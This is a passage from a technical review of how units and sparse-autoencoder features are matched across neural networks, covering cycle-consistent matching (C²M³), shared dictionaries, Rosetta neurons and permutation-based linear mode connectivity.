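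The search uses the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which works as follows:

1. Start with the identity matrix for every network and layer.
2. Compute the gradient of the objective with respect to every permutation. Each gradient adds up contributions from all the other networks and from both the layer's own weights and the next layer's.
3. For each gradient, solve an assignment problem to find the permutation that agrees with it best.
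4. Find the step size $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 that raises the objective most, using the same $\alpha$ for all networks and layers.
5. Replace each matrix $P$ by $(1-\alpha)P + \alpha\Pi$, where $\Pi$ is the permutation from step 3, and repeat from step 2 until the objective stops improving.

The matrices can be soft matches while the algorithm runs, because step 5 mixes two permutations. Crisostomi and colleagues prove that the algorithm approaches a stationary point, where no small step improves the match, but this may not be the best solution. For three ResNet20s, the algorithm took between 33 seconds and 12 minutes, depending on their width.

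To merge the networks, they average the reordered weights. Averaging makes the merged network's activations vary too little, so they also apply REPAIR, a correction that rescales the activations to restore the mean and standard deviation of the original networks.

### Merging results

The table compares C²M³ with MergeMany, a method by Ainsworth and colleagues, on test accuracy after merging five networks with different random starting weights. MergeMany sets aside one network at a time, averages the rest, and matches that network to the average. It goes through the networks in random order until the matches stop changing. EMNIST contains handwritten letters, while CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain photographs in 10 and 100 classes.

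| Data and network | MergeMany | MergeMany with REPAIR | C²M³ | C²M³ with REPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST, simple network | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| EMNIST, ResNet | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

C²M³ is better in every row, but without REPAIR it leads by more than three points only for the ResNet on EMNIST. Most of its advantage appears after REPAIR is applied. Crisostomi and colleagues say this is because REPAIR needs to take its activation statistics from meaningful networks, which the reordered networks in the common reference space provide.

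MergeMany is consistent too, so this comparison doesn't show that consistency itself helps. MergeMany reorders each network until all of them fit one average, which gives every network a permutation $P_X$, as C²M³ does. The two methods differ in how they search for the permutations.

Another of their experiments tests the constraint better. They matched five networks jointly, merged only some of them, and compared the result with matching only the networks to be merged. For groups of three or four, matching only those networks worked better, as expected. But for pairs, the joint match gave better merged networks, even though it was not optimised for any particular pair. The three extra networks must have helped the solver find a better solution than it found from the pair alone.

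C²M³ failed on ImageNet. When Crisostomi and colleagues merged three ResNet50 classifiers, C²M³ and MergeMany both had chance accuracy (0.1%) before REPAIR. After REPAIR, MergeMany reached 30% and C²M³ only 7%. The team attributes this to the hardest pair, as in the earlier example of three ResNet50s of which only two pairs merge well. One bad pair worsens the result of a method that has to satisfy all three.

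I find this explanation incomplete.

MergeMany's matches must also be consistent across all three pairs, and it reached 30% on the same networks, so consistency alone can't explain why C²M³ reached only 7%. Also, only one of the three networks used to illustrate the hard pair is among the three that Crisostomi and colleagues merged. The cause may instead be the objective or the search. Crisostomi and colleagues suggest merging the networks one after another along a path of pairs that merge well, which would avoid using the worst match directly.

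In a later account of the method, the doctoral thesis *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) describes the common reference space as a place to average networks without favouring any of them. It concludes that C²M³ consistently outperforms earlier methods, although the ImageNet experiment is still in the appendix. All the tests used convolutional or simple fully connected networks. It is an open question whether the method works for large transformers, because their attention layers allow more complicated rearrangements. The thesis also proposes treating the search as a quadratic assignment problem, which would explicitly represent the dependence between neighbouring layers.

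### One dictionary for several models

For SAE features, the counterpart of a common reference space is a dictionary that several models share from the start. *SharedSAE* trains one for four language models with about a billion parameters each (Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3). Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but feature 17, for example, is meant to be the same feature in all of them. Features are matched by number, so following the matches from model to model and back always leads to the original feature.

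Training has to make the shared numbers mean the same thing in all four models. The models process the same text, and each model's encoder computes how active every feature should be. The method scales these four lists to equal length, adds them, and keeps the features with the highest totals for all four models. Each decoder must then reconstruct its own model's activations, both from that model's feature activations and from those of the other models. In half of the training steps, the method selects features using only one randomly chosen model's list, so that the dictionary also works when only one model is running.

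The shared dictionary explains 80.3% of the variance in the models' activations on average, compared with 83.1% for a separate SAE per model. When each model selects features independently, the median correlation of a feature between models is 0.79, compared with 0.45 for separately trained SAEs.

It matters that each model selects its features independently, because joint selection makes a feature available to all the models or to none, which raises the correlation whether or not they represent the same thing. Even the figure of 0.79 comes from encoders that training pushed to agree. Models that share a feature number also don't always use that feature on the same text. When each model picks its 128 most active features for the same piece of text, all four agree on only 59 on average.

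### What to measure instead of loop error

If consistency is built into the matching, we can't use the loop test to tell good matches from bad ones, because every loop closes even when we choose $P_A$, $P_B$ and $P_C$ at random. The drop in loop distance from about 41 with pairwise weight matching to exactly 0 with C²M³ is therefore not evidence of better matches.

What we can measure is how much worse the matches fit each pair of networks. Let $S_{BA}$ be the table of correlations between the units of B and A, and let $P^{\text{direct}}_{BA}$ be the best match for that pair alone. The fit lost to the constraint is

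$$\frac1n\Big(\langle P^{\text{direct}}_{BA},\, S_{BA}\rangle - \langle P_B P_A^\top,\, S_{BA}\rangle\Big),$$

which is the drop in the average correlation between partners. On the data used for matching, it can't be negative, because the Hungarian algorithm finds the best direct match. If it is zero for every pair, the direct matches were already consistent, apart from ties.

In the earlier example of three networks with two opposite units each, every direct match has an average correlation of 0.5, but following the matches around all three networks doesn't lead back to the starting unit. A consistent solution can keep 0.5 for at most two pairs of networks. The third pair gets −0.5, so its matched units tend to respond in opposite directions. This reduces the loop error to zero but lowers the correlation for that pair by 1. The choice of pair is arbitrary because all three options fit equally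 well. Studies should report the loss for every pair, because an average can hide one very bad match.

Counting the units whose partner changed also helps. If many partners changed but little fit was lost, the constraint probably just settled which of several near-identical units to use. If the fit fell sharply, the networks may not have a common set of units to match. With weight matching, the constraint can even improve the fit because the solver doesn't always find the best direct match, as in the pairs that merged better after joint matching.

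Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, made a similar comparison for whole activation spaces. They reduced the activations of five small language models to 100 dimensions and rotated each model's activations into a common space. They then used a text's activations in one model to find the same text among 32 candidates in another, where chance is 3%. In the final layer, matching through the common space succeeded 91–93% of the time, compared with 82–85% for linear maps fitted to each pair of models separately. In the middle layers, it succeeded only 26–40% of the time, compared with 56–67% for the pairwise maps.

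These differences don't isolate the effect of consistency, because rotations are also much more restricted than the pairwise maps. The pairwise maps had up to four million parameters and were fitted on only 128 texts, so they may have overfitted in the final layer. A fairer test would compare the common space with separate rotations for each pair, on texts that neither method used for fitting.

The best common space also depends on what it is used for. *Multi-Way Representation Alignment* (2026) finds that rotations preserve the geometry needed to connect parts of different models, while methods that maximise agreement between models work better for finding the same item in another model. It also reports that a common space can improve weak links between dissimilar models, the opposite of what Crisostomi and colleagues suspect happened on ImageNet.

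Networks added later provide a second kind of evidence. We fix the common reference space, match a new network D to it, and check how well D fits. For one-to-one matches, we can also compare the match from D to C through the common space with a direct match from D to C. The two matches can disagree, so this loop is a real test again.

In one experiment, *SharedSAE* trains the dictionary on three of the four models, freezes it, and then trains only an encoder and a decoder for the fourth. Averaged over the four choices of added model, the reconstruction explained 97.9% as much variance as that model's own separate SAE. The added model's features correlated with those of the other models as strongly as if it had been included from the start. For Hunyuan-1.8B, a model released after the dictionary was trained, the reconstruction was slightly better than that of its own SAE.

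The dictionary can't have adapted to the new model, which wasn't used to train it, so this is stronger evidence than the results for the original four models. But the new encoder still learns to select the features that the other models select. Its success shows that those features can be read from the new model's activations, but not necessarily that a separately trained SAE would have found them.

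The choice of new models also matters. In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) connect language models through a shared space without sparse features. They freeze the space after training and then fit a pair of linear maps for each new model. When they left each of five models out of training in turn and added it afterwards, its activations identified the same text in another model at least 99.6% of the time on familiar kinds of text, and 61–78% of the time on new kinds. Training on all five together gave similar figures. However, they had selected the models by first testing whether a linear map could connect each candidate to a Llama model. The candidates they kept scored at least 90% on this test and the rest scored 5% or less, so the good results apply only to models already known to be compatible.

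## The view that single units are the wrong things to match

Using a common reference space means assuming that the networks share a list of units. If two networks represent the same content but divide it among their units differently, correcting the matches can't make them cycle-consistent, and forcing them to be consistent only hides the mismatch. According to this view, we should compare groups of units, or the subspaces they span, instead of single units.

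### Units that match only in groups

The view that single units are the wrong things to match dates back to the first work on matching trained networks. In the first layer of the image classifiers that Li and colleagues compared, 17% of units had no partner in the other network with a correlation above 0.5. The share was 37% in the second layer, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth.

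To test whether groups of units match better than single units, Li and colleagues trained a linear map that predicts each unit of one network from all the units in the same layer of the other, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. In the first layer, the map used an average of 4.7 units per prediction and had an error of 0.235, compared with 0.170 without the penalty. In the second layer, it used an average of 2.5 units and had an error of 0.392, compared with 0.372. A few units predict almost as well as the whole layer. Li and colleagues also clustered the units of both networks together by correlation. One cluster contained four units from one network and three from the other, all of which responded to green objects.

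The evidence is weaker in the deeper layers. With the heaviest penalty, the error was about 0.5 in every layer, which is presumably the error of predicting nothing. In the third to fifth layers, the error never fell below 0.38, even when the map could use every unit, and Li and colleagues don't know why. Groups therefore worked best in the two layers where single units also matched best. Some clusters contained units from only one network, so groups, like single units, can lack a counterpart.

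### Unstable features in a reproducible subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues studied the same question for SAE features on a much larger scale. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2, using the same text in the same order, so only the initial weights differed. For each feature of one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a decoder similarity to it of at least 0.7. Roughly half the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs. Another 8–10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. About 8% were still unstable after training on ten times as much text.

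The unstable features have structure that different SAEs share. Gerasimov and colleagues measured their effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions that a set of vectors spreads over. In a space of 768 dimensions, it was 450 to 500 for unstable features and about 620 for an equal number of stable ones. They then took the $r$ directions that best describe the unstable features of one SAE. These directions captured the unstable features of a second SAE almost as well as the second SAE's own best $r$ directions did.

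But a random 500-dimensional subspace would capture about $500/768 = 65\%$ of any set of vectors, so the overlap is only informative for much smaller $r$. Another of their tests avoids this problem. They trained a classifier to recognise, from the decoder vector alone, the features that never reappeared. It worked about as well on SAEs from other seeds as on the one it was trained on, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of about 0.73. Labelling every feature as unstable would score below 0.2. The unstable features from different seeds therefore do lie in the same region.

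To explain this, Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic dictionary in 32 dimensions, with 80 features in general directions and 20 in a shared plane. SAEs trained on it recovered the 80 features almost perfectly with every seed. Features from the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, although the subspaces the SAEs learned for them overlapped well above chance.

This synthetic model shows that a shared subspace can produce unstable features, but it doesn't show that single units are the wrong things to match. The plane contains 20 true features that the SAEs failed to find. Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered these features by subtracting the other features from each activation and clustering what was left. Instability also depended on the type of SAE, and fewer than 1% of features were unstable with an ordinary sparsity penalty instead of a fixed number of active features,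 although the reconstructions were worse.

### No canonical list of features

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue more generally, in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, that SAEs do not find a canonical set of units, meaning a unique and complete list of features that cannot be divided further. They show that SAE dictionaries are incomplete by combining features from SAEs of different sizes. They also train an SAE on the decoder vectors of another SAE, and find that features of a large SAE often decompose into combinations of features from a smaller one.

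A feature may therefore have no correct partner at some steps of a loop through SAEs of different sizes, as in the earlier example of a feature that splits in two. The argument is weaker for SAEs of the same size. A dictionary can be reproducible without being canonical, because every seed might combine the same simpler features in the same way. Gerasimov and colleagues' results suggest that seeds do this for about half of the features.

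### Group closure

Suppose networks A, B and C each have three units that respond to green objects in almost the same way. The match from A to B sends 1→2, 2→1 and 3→3. The match from B to C sends 1→1, 2→3 and 3→2, and the match from C to A sends 1→3, 2→1 and 3→2.

| Start | In B | In C | Returns as |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | $b_2$ | $c_3$ | $a_2$ |
| $a_2$ | $b_1$ | $c_1$ | $a_3$ |
| $a_3$ | $b_3$ | $c_2$ | $a_1$ |

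No unit returns to itself, so the closure rate is zero. But every unit returns to the group of green detectors. If $g(i)$ is the group of unit $i$ and $L(i)$ is the number under which it returns, the group closure rate is

$$\frac1n\,\#\{\,i : g(L(i)) = g(i)\,\},$$

which is 1 here. If every group has only one member, it equals the ordinary closure rate.

Loops are more likely to close by chance when groups are larger. In a random loop, a unit returns to its own group with a probability equal to the group's share of the layer, so the chance level is $\sum_g (n_g/n)^2$ for groups of size $n_g$. For 512 units, that is about 0.6% with groups of three, 12.5% with eight groups of 64, and 100% with a single group. A group closure rate therefore needs to be reported with its chance level.

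### What every loop leaves unchanged

In the example, the loop mixes up the three green detectors but does not change the sum of their activations. Salahshour's theorem generalizes this observation to individuals who translate between private codes. If the translations preserve lengths and the translation in the opposite direction undoes each one, then the whole collective can share exactly what every loop leaves unchanged. One-to-one matches satisfy both conditions, so the theorem applies to them.

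For a one-to-one match, the loop preserves a weighted sum of activations if all units in the same cycle have the same weight. The number of independent sums preserved therefore equals the number of cycles, counting each unit that returns to itself as a cycle. In the earlier six-unit example of two loops with the same closure rate, the loop with two swaps preserves four independent sums, and the one with a cycle of four preserves three.

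The matrix $T$ from permutation synchronisation, which stacks all the pairwise matches, gives the same count. With $N$ networks, the number of eigenvalues equal to $N$ is the number of sums that every loop preserves. In the earlier five-unit example, where units 4 and 5 swap, $T$ had four eigenvalues of 3. The preserved sums are the activations of units 1, 2 and 3, and the total of units 4 and 5. When matches are imperfect, eigenvalues slightly below $N$ indicate nearly preserved content, which a count of cycles would miss.

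Several loops together can preserve less than each loop does alone. In Salahshour's example, one loop makes a quarter turn about a vertical axis and another makes a quarter turn about a horizontal one. Each loop preserves its own axis, but no direction is preserved by both. Similarly, if one loop swaps units 1 and 2 and another swaps units 2 and 3, together they merge all three units into a single group and preserve only their total.

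Group closure computed on these merged groups is always 100%, because the groups consist of the units that the loops exchange. The number of groups is more informative. A random loop through 512 units has about seven cycles on average, and two independent random loops merge the entire layer into one group about 99.8% of the time. If many separate groups remain after several loops, the matches must have something in common.

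### Maps between whole spaces

The subspace view suggests replacing the permutation with a map that can mix units. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* does this for image-text models such as CLIP, SigLIP and FLAVA. For each pair of models, it finds the rotation (possibly with a reflection) that brings their image embeddings closest together. In every group of three models tested, mapping embeddings from model A to model C through model B worked almost as well as the direct rotation, and sometimes better. The tests measured how similar the embeddings were and how well the models could still classify images.

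The study's real loop test is the comparison through a third model. Its round trips between two models lost almost no accuracy, but they are weaker evidence, because the rotation fitted in the reverse direction is the exact inverse of the forward one if both use the same data. To avoid this, the researchers fitted the two directions on separate random selections of 95% of the training pairs. But two such selections share about 95% of their pairs, so the round trips show little more than that the fit is stable.

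Rotations can close a loop when unit matches do not. Suppose each network has three units that respond to directions in the same plane. A's units point at 0°, 120° and 240°, B's at 40°, 160° and 280°, and C's at 80°, 200° and 320°. If inputs are spread evenly over the plane, the correlation between two units is the cosine of the angle between them. Each unit's best match in the next network, by a wide margin, is the one 40° further around, with a correlation of 0.77. The loop therefore takes $a_1$ from 0° to 40°, then to 80°, and then to 120°, which is $a_2$. The other units also fail to return to themselves.

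Yet the three networks contain exactly the same information. We can compute B's first unit from A's three units without error:

$$b_1 = 0.51\,a_1 + 0.12\,a_2 - 0.63\,a_3 .$$

Maps of this kind bring every activation pattern back unchanged after a full loop. Group closure is also 100%, but here it does not show how much the networks share. The one-to-one loop preserves only the sum $a_1 + a_2 + a_3$, which is always zero because the three directions cancel, so it preserves nothing useful even though the networks share everything.

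However, the success of rotations does not show that units fail to correspond. A permutation is a special kind of rotation in this broad sense, so rotations would also close the loop if every unit had an exact partner. The entries of the fitted matrix can show whether units correspond. The squared entries in each row add up to 1. If units correspond, one entry per row should account for nearly all of this total, whereas in a random rotation of 512 dimensions the largest accounts for only about 2%.

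There is also less reason to expect matching units in these models than in the hidden layers of an ordinary network. Their training objective depends only on the angles between image and text embeddings, so rotating both together does not change the objective, and no set of axes is special. In a hidden layer, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so most rotations would change what the network computes. The good results for rotations are therefore weak evidence about whether hidden neurons match.

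*Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) instead uses loops to choose between rotations. It fits several candidate rotations between the brain activity of each pair of people, starting from different random seeds, and keeps the combination for which direct and composed rotations agree best. Agreement between two rotations $R$ and $R'$ in $d$ dimensions is $\operatorname{tr}(R^\top R')/d$, which is the closure rate when both are permutations. Since the rotations are selected for agreement, good agreement afterwards is not independent evidence that they are right. The score also doesn't distinguish between small errors everywhere and large errors in a few dimensions. A value of 0.9 could mean that the two rotations differ by 26° in every direction, or that 5% of the dimensions are reversed and the rest match perfectly.

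### Keeping only mutual nearest neighbours

Defenders of single-unit matching can reply that some units clearly do correspond, and that we should compare only those. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* studies such units, called Rosetta neurons, by keeping only pairs in which each unit is the other's best match. For language models, it uses about 10 million tokens of text and compares models from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families with up to about 30 billion parameters.

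The number of Rosetta neurons grows as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. Between the smallest and largest language models, the total rises about 50-fold, from 40,000 to 2 million. The number of Rosetta neurons should therefore rise by a factor of 7 to 15, while their share of all neurons falls by a factor of 3 to 7. Untrained networks have few matched pairs, and their number does not grow systematically with size.

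The study explains this with a model in which features compete for neurons. The feature with importance rank $r$ reduces the loss in proportion to $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta > 1$. Let $s_r$ be the strength of that feature in its best neuron, relative to everything else that neuron responds to. A network with $N$ neurons has a limited budget for isolating features, so it solves

$$\max_{s_r \ge 0} \sum_r r^{-\beta}\log(1+s_r) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N ,$$

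where $\kappa$ is a constant. The best solution isolates only the most important features, and their number grows like $N^{1/\beta}$. The observed exponents correspond to a $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2. All other features remain mixed together in ways that differ from network to network.

If this explanation is right, much of the subspace view is also right, because most neurons in a large model would have no good partner, and the fraction without one would grow with model size. The study also notes that subspaces may carry some computations without showing up as matching neurons, and that Rosetta neurons don't capture everything the models share.

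Still, some of the neurons that pass the matching test are useful for more than matching. One Rosetta neuron that responds to JavaScript identified JavaScript functions in a multilingual collection of code with an F1 score of 0.98, while a neuron outside the Rosetta set that also responds to JavaScript scored 0.09. This is a single hand-picked example, but the scores do not depend on the similarity between models.

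The filter selects the units most likely to pass the loop test, which is a problem for the test. A unit that represents one feature cleanly tends to have strong correlations with its partners and no close competing matches, and under those conditions a longer loop has to close.

Suppose 20% of a layer's units represent a single feature and return to themselves 95% of the time, while the other 80% are mixtures and return 5% of the time. The layer's closure rate is 23%. If the filter keeps 90% of the single-feature units and 10% of the mixtures, the closure rate among the retained units is 67%, although no match has improved and only 26% of the units remain.

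It also helps to select A's units by their mutual partners in networks D and E, and then test them on a loop through B and C. This still favours clean units, which is the purpose of the filter, but it no longer favours units that happened to match well in the loop being tested. The Rosetta study does not run a loop test. To find neurons common to three families, it matches two of them to a shared model and keeps the shared model's neurons that have a partner in both. It does not check whether those two partners match each other.

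### Telling the wrong units from a poor matcher

We can't tell from an open loop alone whether the units have no counterparts or the matcher failed to find them, but we can test how well units in the next network predict a unit that fails to return. If the matcher is poor, some single unit should predict it nearly as well as any group does, and a better matcher should find that unit and close the loop. If single units are the wrong things to match, even the best single unit should predict it badly, while a small group should predict it well.

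In the plane example, the best partner accounts for only 59% of a unit's variance, while the three units together account for all of it. More data or a better solver would not change this. A similar result in trained networks would support the subspace view if the group maps also returned activations to their starting values around a loop of three networks.

A group of units has an unfair advantage over a single unit because adding predictors never worsens the fit to the training data. The comparison should therefore use new inputs and include randomly chosen groups of the same size. If groups also predict poorly, as in the deeper layers that Li and colleagues studied, the networks may not share the content, or the maps may be too simple to reveal it.

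For SAEs, one can also check the matcher by comparing the matches found from the encoder with those found from the decoder, as Paulo and Belrose did. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the two sets of matches can agree on most features' partners even when far fewer pairs are strongly similar. Mostly random matches would not agree this often, so the low similarity is then more likely to come from the features themselves than from the matcher.

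*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) proposes checking a match by comparing the effect of removing a feature with the effect of removing its partner from another seed, instead of relying on similarity between vectors. In the image model DINOv2, the share of matched pairs that pass this test rises from layer 6 to layer 11. It would be good evidence for matching groups if removing a feature had the same effect as removing a small group of features from the other autoencoder, but not the same effect as removing any single feature there.

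Even then, the problem may be the SAE. The synthetic features in a shared plane were real single units that the SAEs did not recover. One could test for this by changing how the dictionaries are trained while keeping the matcher fixed. If the new dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well and their features return to themselves around the cycle, then single units were the right things to match, and the original SAEs had found the wrong units.

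## How well matches compose in trained networks

All three views depend on how matches between real networks compose. Crisostomi and colleagues closed a loop through three trained networks. Three other teams chained matches without returning to the start, and checked whether the composed match works as well as a direct one. For one-to-one matches, comparing the composed and direct matches unit by unit would be equivalent to closing the loop, but none of the three teams did this. Two measured how well the matched networks merge, and the third measured how similar the matched features' descriptions are, so their results don't give a closure rate.

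### A loop through three networks

Crisostomi and colleagues matched three networks in pairs with Git Re-Basin, the weight matching algorithm of Ainsworth and colleagues. They then applied the three matches in turn to one network, taking its units around the full loop, and measured how far the resulting weights were from the originals.

| Loop | Distance from the starting weights |
|---|---|
| A to B to C to A | 41.07 |
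| B to C to A to B | 41.18 |
| C to A to B to C | 41.19 |

With C²M³, all three distances are zero by construction.

The distance shows that some units did not return to their original positions. The returned network still computes the same function, so these errors matter only when someone averages it with the original.

The three distances also describe a single loop, whose closure rate is the same from every starting point. They differ slightly because the three networks have different weights. Their close agreement therefore doesn't show whether loops through other networks would give similar values.

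Crisostomi and colleagues give neither a closure rate nor a random baseline, so it is hard to say whether 41 is large. If A's weights, written as one vector, average close to zero, a random reordering moves that vector by about $\sqrt2$ times its norm. For a norm of 29, that distance is 41, so the loop would have moved the weights as far as a random reordering does. For a norm of 290, the random distance is 410, and the loop's squared distance would be only 1% of the random one. The team also calls its measure the "$\ell_2$ loss", which could mean either the distance or its square.

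Their loss curves are more informative. On the straight line between A and the returned network, the loss rises and the accuracy falls, so the two networks lie in different low-loss regions, or basins. If the loop had only swapped units with nearly identical weights, the returned network would be almost the same as A and there would be no barrier, so some units must have traded places with quite different ones. The curves don't show how many, but comparing them with the barrier between A and a randomly reordered copy of A would give a rough idea. Crisostomi repeats the three distances in the 2026 thesis.

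### Weak and strong linear connectivity

Two networks are linearly connected if there is essentially no loss barrier between them. Many people suspect that separately trained networks become linearly connected once their units are in the right order. In *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) point out that this claim can mean two different things for a set of networks.

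Under weak linear connectivity, every pair of networks A and B has a permutation $P_{BA}$, possibly different for each pair, that removes the barrier between B and the reordered A. Under strong linear connectivity, each network X has a single permutation $P_X$, and all pairs are linearly connected once each network is reordered by its own permutation. Merging three or more networks without extra loss requires the strong version.

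Strong connectivity implies weak connectivity. If $P_A$ and $P_B$ map a common list of units to A and B, as in the common reference space described earlier, then $P_{BA} = P_B P_A^\top$ removes the barrier between A and B. The converse holds if and only if the pairwise permutations are cycle consistent, because that is exactly when we can write them all in this form.

However, an open loop does not rule out strong connectivity. Several permutations may remove the barrier between the same two networks, and the solver may have returned ones that are inconsistent with each other. Sharma and colleagues likewise do not treat a failure to find suitable permutations in their own experiments as evidence that none exist. They argue that earlier experiments support only weak connectivity, because those experiments matched networks in pairs.

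### Aligning two networks through a third

Sharma and colleagues looked for strong connectivity by training three networks, A, B and C, independently, matching A and B to C, and measuring the barrier between the reordered A and the reordered B. This tests the composed match from A through C to B. They compared it with matching A to B directly, using both weight matching and activation matching on VGG-16 and ResNet-20 image classifiers of increasing width.

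The barrier between A and B fell as the networks became wider, but it remained much higher than when A and B were matched directly. The matches that connect A and B to C therefore did not put A and B in the same basin. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the matching algorithms may be the cause, and conjecture that sufficiently wide networks are strongly connected.

The falling barrier is weaker evidence for this conjecture than it may seem, because direct matching also improves with width. When Crisostomi and colleagues matched pairs of ResNet20s with Git Re-Basin on CIFAR-10, the average test barrier was 0.86 at twice the standard width, 0.80 at four times, 0.13 at eight times and 0.07 at sixteen times. A composed match should therefore improve too, even if the gap between it and a direct match stays the same. Showing that matches compose better in wide networks would require evidence that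 the composed barrier approaches the direct one as width increases.

Other experiments by Sharma and colleagues, designed for a different purpose, suggest that matches compose better. They trained two networks from different starting weights and found a permutation that matches them at the end of training. They then applied this permutation to earlier checkpoints of the same two runs. The error barrier was 3–8% throughout training, compared with about 70% between the trained networks without matching.

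They also copied both networks partway through training and finished training the copies with the data in a different order. For copies made after about the fifth epoch, the permutation found for the original pair also aligned the copies. We can read this as a three-step chain that works well, from the copy of A to A, then to B, and then to the copy of B. The first and last steps leave every unit in its place because each copy shares its early training with the original.

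A composed match can be better than a direct one. Sharma and colleagues pruned both networks by repeatedly removing the smallest 20% of the remaining weights and retraining. They then matched the pruned networks in two ways, directly by their weights and with the permutation found for the unpruned networks. The second match gave a lower barrier. It is equivalent to composing the matches from pruned A to full A, full A to full B, and full B to pruned B, with each unit again keeping its place in the first and last steps. Weight matching does poorly on heavily pruned networks, and the composed match avoids using it on them. So when a composed match and a direct match disagree, the direct one isn't necessarily right.

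The same permutation can transfer a pruning pattern, meaning the list of weights to keep. Sharma and colleagues applied A's pattern to the reordered B, reset B's remaining weights to their values from early in training, and retrained. B reached the accuracy of the full network with as little as 6.8% of its weights. Without reordering, A's pattern failed at every level of pruning. This is good evidence that many matched units play similar roles, and it doesn't depend on averaging two networks.

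### Matching by similarity and matching by loss

How well matches compose also depends on what the solver optimises. Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024), in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, compared weight matching with a method that ignores similarity and searches directly for the permutation that makes the averaged network work best:

$$\arg\min_P\ \mathcal L\!\left(\tfrac12\big(\Theta_A + P[\Theta_B]\big)\right),$$

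where $P[\Theta_B]$ stands for B's weights after reordering. They matched B to A and C to A with each method, and then averaged each pair. Nobody had matched B and C to each other, so that pair tests the composed match through A.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each average loses. The MLPs are simple fully connected networks, and Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothes.

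| Network and data | Matching | A with B | A with C | B with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | Weights | 8.4 | 7.6 | 10.1 |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | Loss | 4.9 | 5.8 | 32.0 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Weights | 3.3 | 3.0 | 7.2 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Loss | 15.0 | 13.9 | 34.5 |
| MLP, Fashion-MNIST | Weights | 1.9 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| MLP, Fashion-MNIST | Loss | 2.7 | 2.5 | 16.0 |
| MLP, MNIST | Weights | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
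| MLP, MNIST | Loss | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.3 |

With weight matching, the composed match loses between 1.3 and 2.6 times as much accuracy as the direct matches. With loss-based matching, it loses six to eight times as much in three of the four cases. On VGG11, loss-based matching gives better direct matches than weight matching but a far worse composed match, so the quality of direct matches is a poor guide to how well they compose. However, the direct results for VGG11 with weight matching vary a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 5 to 6 points.

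ResNet20 is an exception. With weight matching, the composed match lowers accuracy about 2.3 times as much as the direct matches do, and with loss-based matching about 2.4 times as much. Much of the loss-based method's disadvantage on this network was already present in its direct matches. If we use the rise in loss instead, the ratios are 2.5 and 3.7, so weight matching still composes somewhat better.

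The experiment doesn't include a direct match between B and C. The pairs that include A are a reasonable substitute, since Ito and colleagues trained all three networks in the same way. The experiment has few repetitions, three according to the main text and five according to the appendix. Like those of Sharma and colleagues, the results concern merging and don't show how many units would return to themselves.

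### Why weight matches compose better

Ito and colleagues explain the difference by splitting each layer's weight matrix into simple parts, a method known as singular value decomposition:

$$W = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^\top .$$

Each part measures how far the input points in the direction $v_i$ and adds a proportional amount of the direction $u_i$ to the output. The singular value $s_i$ is the strength of that part. In separately trained networks, the strengths in the hidden layers are almost identical, but the directions differ.

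Reordering the units changes the directions but not the strengths. Ito and colleagues show that weight matching is equivalent to maximising

$$\sum_{\ell,i,j} s^A_{\ell,i}\, s^B_{\ell,j}\,\big(u^A_{\ell,i}\cdot P_\ell u^B_{\ell,j}\big)\big(v^A_{\ell,i}\cdot P_{\ell-1} v^B_{\ell,j}\big),$$

where $P_\ell$ reorders B's units in layer $\ell$. The strengths act as weights in this sum. Aligning two parts of strength 10 can contribute 100, and aligning two parts of strength 1 can contribute only 1. Weight matching therefore mostly aligns the strong parts.

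In most of the networks studied, the inputs to hidden layers point mainly along the strong directions, so aligning these directions is enough to make two layers behave alike. In one example, two 3-by-3 matrices share only their strongest part. The matrices are 1.24 apart, but they give almost the same output for an input along the shared direction. This explains why merging can work even when weight matching has barely brought the networks closer. For ResNet20, matching reduced the distance between the weights by only 7%, from 711 to 661, yet the merged network lost little accuracy.

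The strong directions can also align two networks through a third. If B's strong directions line up with A's, and C's do too, then B's and C's should line up with each other. Ito and colleagues confirmed that the directions of B and C are partly aligned after weight matching, even though B and C were not matched to each other.

Loss-based matching gives no such guarantee, because it requires only that the average of A and the reordered B has a low loss. This doesn't force matched units to resemble each other. For ResNet20, the distance between the weights was 711 before and after loss-based matching, so the matched units were no more alike in their weights than units paired by position. Weight matching and loss-based matching can give very different permutations for the same two networks, and both can allow the networks to merge. A low barrier between two networks is therefore weak evidence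 that their units are correctly matched.

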